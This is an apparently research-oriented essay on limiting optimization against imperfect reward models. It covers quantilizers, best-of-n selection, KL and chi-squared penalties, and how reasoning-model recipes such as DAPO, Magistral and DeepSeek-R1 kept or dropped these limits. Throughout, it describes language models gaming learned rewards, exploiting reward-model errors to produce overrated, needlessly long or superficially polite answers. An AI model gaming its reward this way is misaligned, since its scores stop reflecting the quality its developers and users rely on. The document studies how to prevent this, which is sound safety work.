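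The chi-squared penalty prevented the loss with the weakest reward model, but most of the other differences between the methods are too small to be sure of. Huang and colleagues used the best penalty strength for each case but kept the number of answers in best-of-n at 8,192. A well-chosen smaller number would have avoided some of the damage.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* tests how stronger selection affects the true reward under many different scores. The experiment follows a design by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, who had also found that the true reward can rise and then fall. One reward model, trained on human preferences, stands in for the true reward. The team trained much smaller proxy models to imitate its preferences, using between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons. In some runs, they added 25% noise to the labels to simulate human disagreement.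 They then selected from 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs the true reward rose and then fell as selection got stronger, and when a proxy was wrong throughout, the best choice was not to select at all.

*Sample, Don't Search* (2025) reports the same decline in its own experiments. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows accuracy on school mathematics rising and then falling as best-of-n draws more answers. Its proposed remedy is to estimate how uncertain the reward model is about each answer, subtract that uncertainty from the answer's score, and pick the answer with the highest result. Gillen's agent skips very uncertain policies for a similar reason.

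### Finding the stopping point

The most direct method for finding where to stop optimizing the proxy is HedgeTune, from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. Designers collect a batch of ordinary answers that have both a proxy score and a true score, perhaps from a more expensive reward model. They can then estimate the average true score of best-of-n for any n, without drawing new answers, by weighting each true score by n·uⁿ⁻¹, where u is the fraction of answers with a lower proxy score. HedgeTune finds the n at which this average stops rising.

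Designers could use the same batch to tune a quantilizer even more simply, by averaging the true scores in the top fraction for each q. But strong selection depends on very few of the labels. With 10,000 labelled answers, the top 0.1% contains ten, which would probably include no example of a rare disaster. A setting tuned on an average over many prompts can also be wrong for a particular one. Huang and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to know where the decline begins, especially for individual prompts.

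Another HedgeTune experiment used 60,000 answers to one prompt and introduced a controlled error by reversing the relationship between the proxy and the true reward among the top-scoring answers. When the reversal affected 5% of answers, a well-tuned softer rule, similar to the one in the robot simulation, earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

To see how a quantilizer would compare, suppose an answer's true reward equals its percentile up to 0.95, then falls steadily to zero over the top 5%.

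| n | Best of n: true reward | Quantilizer with q = 1/n: true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.19 |

The quantilizer does better than best-of-n under gentle selection and worse under strong selection. At n = 20, it draws only from the overrated answers, while best-of-n avoids them about a third of the time. Tuning therefore matters more for the quantilizer.

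In this example, designers could set q from the average error alone. The hidden cost averages 0.025 over ordinary answers, so Taylor's formula gives q = √(2 × 0.025), or about 0.22. This is also the best q for the true reward, because all the hidden cost lies in the top fraction, as it would in the worst case.

In Huang and colleagues' theory, the n with the best guarantee for best-of-n depends on the size of the score's error. When designers know the average squared error, this n is roughly proportional to the inverse of the typical error, raised to the power of two-thirds. A typical error ten times smaller therefore justifies about 4.6 times as many answers, or roughly two more bits. Their experiments didn't set n from a measured error, so they didn't test this prediction.

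Sriraman and Block use a measure of reliability that is easier to collect. They ask how often the reward model disagrees with the true judge about which of two ordinary answers is better. Call this rate e. If a 1/M-quantilizer's answer competes against an ordinary answer, the reward model prefers the quantilizer's with probability 1 − 1/(2M). Since the quantilizer makes no answer more than M times as likely, selection can multiply the rate of disagreement by at most M. The true judge therefore prefers the quantilizer's answer with a probability of at least

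1 − 1/(2M) − M·e.

This formula is Taylor's guarantee for evenly spread scores, with e in place of k and 1/M in place of q. If the reward model is wrong about one pair in 200, the best M is 10 and the quantilizer's answer wins at least 90% of the time. If it is wrong about more than one pair in eight, the formula can't guarantee a win rate above 50%, which is what ordinary answers get against each other.

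Sriraman and Block proved that no method can have a substantially better guarantee of this kind, and that best-of-n nearly matches it when developers choose n well. A chi-squared penalty can do much worse, although it was the best choice in Huang and colleagues' theory. The results differ because Sriraman and Block counted wins, while Huang and colleagues measured average reward. Counting wins is a poor test of safety because a catastrophic answer counts as one loss, the same as a slightly inferior answer.

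Sriraman and Block proved that something like a quantilizer is close to optimal. But they acknowledge that their variant may be "too conservative in practice", and so weaker than it needs to be on real tasks, because it relies on a worst-case guarantee. They expect best-of-n to remain the dominant method unless developers need performance that doesn't fall as they draw more answers.

### Why a KL penalty is a looser limit

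Unlike a quantilizer's limit, which it can resemble, the KL penalty that developers often use in training doesn't cap how much more likely any single answer can become.

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the penalty has strength β = 0.1. If ordinary scores are spread evenly, the best strategy under the penalty makes the top answer about ten times as likely. If nearly all answers score 0 and one in a million scores 1, the same penalty makes the top answers about 21,500 times as likely. Huang and colleagues point out that this factor can grow exponentially as the penalty gets weaker, so imitating such a strategy by sampling and rejecting answers can take exponentially many draws.

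Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this difference can matter greatly. If the error in the proxy reward has a light tail, meaning that very large errors are rare enough, loosening the KL penalty can make the true reward arbitrarily high. If the error has a heavy tail, some strategies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward but no more true reward than the base model.

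Suppose the error in the proxy follows the Pareto distribution used earlier, where a fraction 1/x² of ordinary answers have an error above x. The average error is 2. One answer in a trillion has an error above a million, and these answers have an average error of two million. Suppose also that a model gives such an answer 1 time in 1,000 and otherwise behaves normally. The table compares this model with a quantilizer that has the same KL divergence.

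| | Model that sometimes exploits huge errors | Quantilizer, q = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the base model (nats) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Chi-squared divergence | About 1 million | 0.02 |
| Most that any answer's probability grows | 1 billion times | 1.02 times |
| Average error | About 2,000 | At most 2.04 |

The change produces only a small KL divergence because KL divergence multiplies the logarithm of the billionfold increase by one in 1,000. Errors with an exponential distribution are much less dangerous. If their average is 1, a change with a KL divergence of 0.02 can raise it only to about 1.2.

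The chi-squared penalty in Laidlaw and colleagues' *Correlated Proxies* is stricter because it averages the increases themselves instead of their logarithms. By this measure, the exploiting model in the table is an extreme departure from the base model. But the penalty limits the average error only if the error has a finite variance under ordinary behaviour, and the Pareto distribution in this example doesn't. The quantilizer's cap requires only a finite average, so it still limits the average error here.

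How much this difference matters in practice depends on the errors of real reward models. Kwa and colleagues searched for outputs with extreme scores and found that the reward models they tested were consistent with light tails. They warn that future rewards may still be heavy-tailed, because such distributions are common in real applications.

A looser limit can also allow more useful behaviour. If the one-in-a-trillion answers were brilliant instead of overrated, the model in the table would produce one of them in every 1,000 replies, while the quantilizer with the same KL divergence would almost never produce one.

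## What developers do when a limit costs performance

Even if a limited agent is strong enough, its developers may loosen the limit to get a little more performance. A commenter on Gillen's January 2023 post argued that this will always be tempting. In the commenter's view, each small increase in optimization does little extra damage, so developers may not notice that they have gone too far until it is too late. The commenter raised this as a problem for later research, since developers would need some way to coordinate on how hard their agents optimize.

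The earlier task with evenly spread scores shows how this could happen. With k = 0.005, the best setting is q = 0.1. Suppose the developers keep cutting q by a tenth.

| Number of cuts | q | Expected score | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.950 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.955 | 0.899 |
| 5 | 0.059 | 0.970 | 0.886 |
| 10 | 0.035 | 0.983 | 0.839 |
| 22 | 0.0098 | 0.995 | 0.487 |

The first cut raises the score by 0.005 and lowers the guarantee by less than 0.001. The last cut raises the score by about 0.0005 and lowers the guarantee by 0.05, to below imitation's 0.495.

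Gillen agreed that the temptation is real, but saw a slight advantage in his version, in which designers derive q from theory instead of choosing it by hand. He hoped this would make them less inclined to change it. His hope has some basis. On this task, q = 0.05 is the best setting only if k is 0.00125, so a developer who wants it has to claim that the score is four times as reliable as before. Other people can check that claim against held-out data, whereas a developer who simply picks q makes no such claim. But a developer under pressure could also understate k, for instance by leaving out the margin for chance variation.

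Language model training offers a partial test of the argument. Developers have long limited how far training can move a model from its starting point, and they often explain in their technical reports when and why they loosened the limit.

### The penalty in training on human feedback

To train a model on human feedback, developers ask people to compare answers, train a reward model to predict their preferences, and adjust the language model so that its answers score well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that a language model trained only to raise the learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors. Developers therefore typically subtract a KL penalty from the reward, equal to β times the language model's divergence from a reference model.

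The reference is often a copy of the language model that has learned from examples of good answers but has not yet gone through this stage. It corresponds to γ, although the penalty doesn't cap how much more likely any one answer can become. Many programs apply the reward at the end of an answer and the penalty at each token. If the trained model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference gives it 0.05, the penalty for that token is β·ln 10, or about 2.3β.

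How much the KL penalty restrains a model depends on its coefficient, β. Suppose training turns a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts into one that always solves it, without changing the relative odds of its correct answers. The KL divergence from the original model is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.69, which cancels most of a reward of 1 for a correct answer. With β = 0.001, the penalty is 0.007. The comparison is rough because many training methods rescale the reward. Recent recipes for training models to reason tend to set β around 0.001 or lower, or to leave the penalty out.

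### Why some reasoning recipes dropped it

Reasoning models write long solutions before giving a final answer. Developers often train them with GRPO, a method that generates a group of answers to each question and makes the above-average ones more likely. GRPO normally includes a KL penalty.

*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and others, removed the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The team reasoned that the penalty suits training on human feedback, where developers want to adjust a model's behaviour without changing it much. A model learning to reason at length can move far from where it started, so the team considered the restriction unnecessary. To avoid reward hacking, they also replaced the reward model with a rule that gives 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else.

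The French developer Mistral also removed the penalty. *Magistral* (2025) says that the model moves far from the reference anyway, and that the benefit of keeping a copy of the reference doesn't justify the extra computation. GRPO needs no separate network to estimate values, and rule-based rewards need no reward model, so the reference may be the only other large network that has to run during training. Like Jermyn's objection to drawing many samples, this objection is about the amount of computation, and it doesn't show that the limit made the model weaker.

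Neither report measures how much the penalty had reduced performance. The DAPO team raised a model's score on the AIME mathematics competition from 30 to 50 and lists the gain from each of five changes, but removing the penalty isn't one of them. Mistral raised its model's accuracy on the same test from 26.8% to 73.6%. It tested some parts of its recipe separately, such as batch size and the rescaling of rewards, but not the removal of the penalty. The model did keep other skills that one might expect it to lose if nothing held it near its starting point. Its score for calling software functions went from 87.2 to 87.4, and its score for following instructions went from 86.8 to 87.4.

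Other teams then adopted the whole recipe. *UloRL* (2025) follows DAPO in removing the penalty, and *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses DAPO as its default method. But removing the penalty doesn't always make a model drift far from the reference model. *Leum-VL Technical Report* (2026) reports that, without the penalty, the KL divergence stayed below 0.3 over 150 training steps. The run was short, and its tasks involved perception more than reasoning.

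### The cap on each update

These recipes keep another limit, which looks more like a quantilizer's. GRPO compares the current model with the slightly older version that wrote the latest batch of answers. Once a token's probability has risen by a set proportion, usually 20%, training stops rewarding further increases. A token with a probability of 0.01 can therefore rise to about 0.012 in one round, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. The DAPO team thought this held back rare but useful reasoning steps, so they raised the upper limit to 28%.

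One report found that a looser cap raised the AIME score from 36 to 38, though two points is less than one problem on a 30-problem test. Mistral set the cap at 26% to 28% for its larger model and found that it had to tune the number carefully to keep training stable. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek used a much looser cap in one stage, with a clip ratio of 10, which allows an elevenfold rise. It reports that a low value can make a model worse, while a high one can make training unstable.

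A cap of this kind does little to limit the total change, because each round starts from the model that the last round produced. If the probability of a very rare token rose by 28% in each of 100 rounds, it would end up about 50 billion times as high as at the start.

### Developers who kept a penalty or moved the reference

DeepSeek kept a weak KL penalty in R1 (β = 0.001) and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps. It explains that a model can move far from the original reference over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference balances room to explore against stable training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early version trained by reinforcement learning alone, trained for 10,400 steps, so the reference changed about 25 times. Replacing γ with the agent's own output 25 times in a quantilizer with q = 0.5 would loosen the original cap by a factor of about 34 million.

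In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao, Hu and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) kept a very small penalty (β = 0.0001), though other teams had dropped theirs. They argued that the case for dropping it often applies to models with no earlier fine-tuning, whereas their model could already write coherent reasoning. Without the penalty or some other remedy, the model soon settled on a narrow set of answers and had little left to learn from. But the penalty could eventually dominate training and stall progress, so they reset the reference from time to time. When they extended their first run unchanged, its scores on programming problems dropped sharply, and a reset restored progress. Each reset also restarted the optimizer, the program that adjusts the model's weights, so the new reference may not be the only reason progress resumed.

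Moving the reference can also help when the reward is learned. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares several ways to loosen the penalty. Weakening it step by step worked notably better than leaving it fixed, and resetting the reference worked better still. According to the paper, a reset keeps the model near answers that the reward model scores accurately, while a weaker penalty lets it move away from them. This supports the critics on one point, since a limit permanently tied to the starting model performed worse than a more flexible one.

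A limit can also raise performance, in which case developers would not be tempted to remove it. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that removing the penalty caused "catastrophic failure" during the training of a trillion-parameter reasoning model. The software that writes answers and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities, and without the penalty this gap kept growing. The answers lost their variety, and the reward eventually crashed. With the penalty, the reward rose steadily.

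Some of the performance loss attributed to the penalty may come from the way programs calculate it. A common formula overcorrects when the trained model gives a token a much lower probability than the reference does. If the reference gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the model gives it 0.001, the formula pushes the token back up with a weight of 499, where the correct weight is about 6. DeepSeek corrected this in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), saying that the error produces noisy updates and can make training unstable. In *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), a model trained on mathematics with β = 0.1 did better on both mathematics and other tasks with correct versions of the penalty than with the faulty one. A developer who tried only the faulty version could conclude that the limit itself reduced performance.

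Developers had not settled on a practice by late 2026. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover later work, finds that most papers include a KL penalty. *Euston* (September 2026), which trains a model to stop agreeing with false mathematics, uses a KL weight of β = 0.001. It notes that this leaves the model a lot of freedom, so it treats testing the model's general abilities after training as essential. Such a test can replace a limit during training if it detects the damage.

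### When a rule can check the answer

The removal of the penalty is, on its own, weak evidence that developers will drop a limit to gain performance. The penalty was there to stop models from exploiting a flawed reward, and a rule that checks the final answer has fewer flaws to exploit. Under Taylor's method, too, designers should select harder when the average error is smaller. DeepSeek-V3.2 fits this pattern. DeepSeek used rules to reward reasoning and a language model to judge general tasks, and it found that different kinds of task needed penalties of different strengths. In mathematics, a weak penalty or none could improve results. But DeepSeek chose the strengths that worked best rather than deriving them from a measured error. In the other recipes, β is also a setting to tune, so Gillen's hope for a limit derived from theory remains untested.

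Even a good rule for checking answers becomes less reliable as problems get harder. Suppose one ordinary answer in 1,000 is wrong but passes the check. If the model solves a problem one time in five, only about 0.5% of the answers that pass are wrong. If it solves the problem one time in 1,000, half of them are. Training could then make wrong answers as common as right ones, or more common, and the reward would be the same either way. A developer who drops a limit because easy problems are checkable may still need one for the hardest problems.

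Developers were more careful with learned rewards. DeepSeek avoided them for R1's reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them during large-scale training. For general tasks, where it had no rule to use, it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that more steps could lead to reward hacking. This too is a limit on optimization, and DeepSeek accepted it because it could see the damage from reward hacking. *Scaling Up RL* describes the typical damage as answers that are superficially polite or needlessly long.

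### Performance given up for something else

A scoring rule can also leave out something people care about. During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. In Mistral's early experiments, models also mixed English, Chinese and Russian. The score covered only correct answers and their format, so mixing languages did not lower it.

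To keep R1's reasoning in one language, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the right language. Its tests showed that this made the model perform slightly worse, but it kept the reward because people prefer reasoning they can read. Mistral gave a bonus of 0.1 to exchanges that stayed in one language and reports that reasoning performance held up. On translated versions of AIME, its model scored 4.3 to 9.9 points lower than in English. Mistral suggests that having to reason in the user's language may be the cause, though the original model showed a similar drop.

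A developer will sometimes give up performance for a quality that the score leaves out, as DeepSeek did for readability, but that loss was slight. Training recipes are also unlikely to show larger sacrifices made for safety, such as delaying a release. Anyone who read R1-Zero's reasoning could see that it mixed languages, and users would have complained. The harm that a quantilizer guards against, however, may not appear in 10,000 ordinary answers, so its developers would have to accept a visible loss for a benefit they might never observe.
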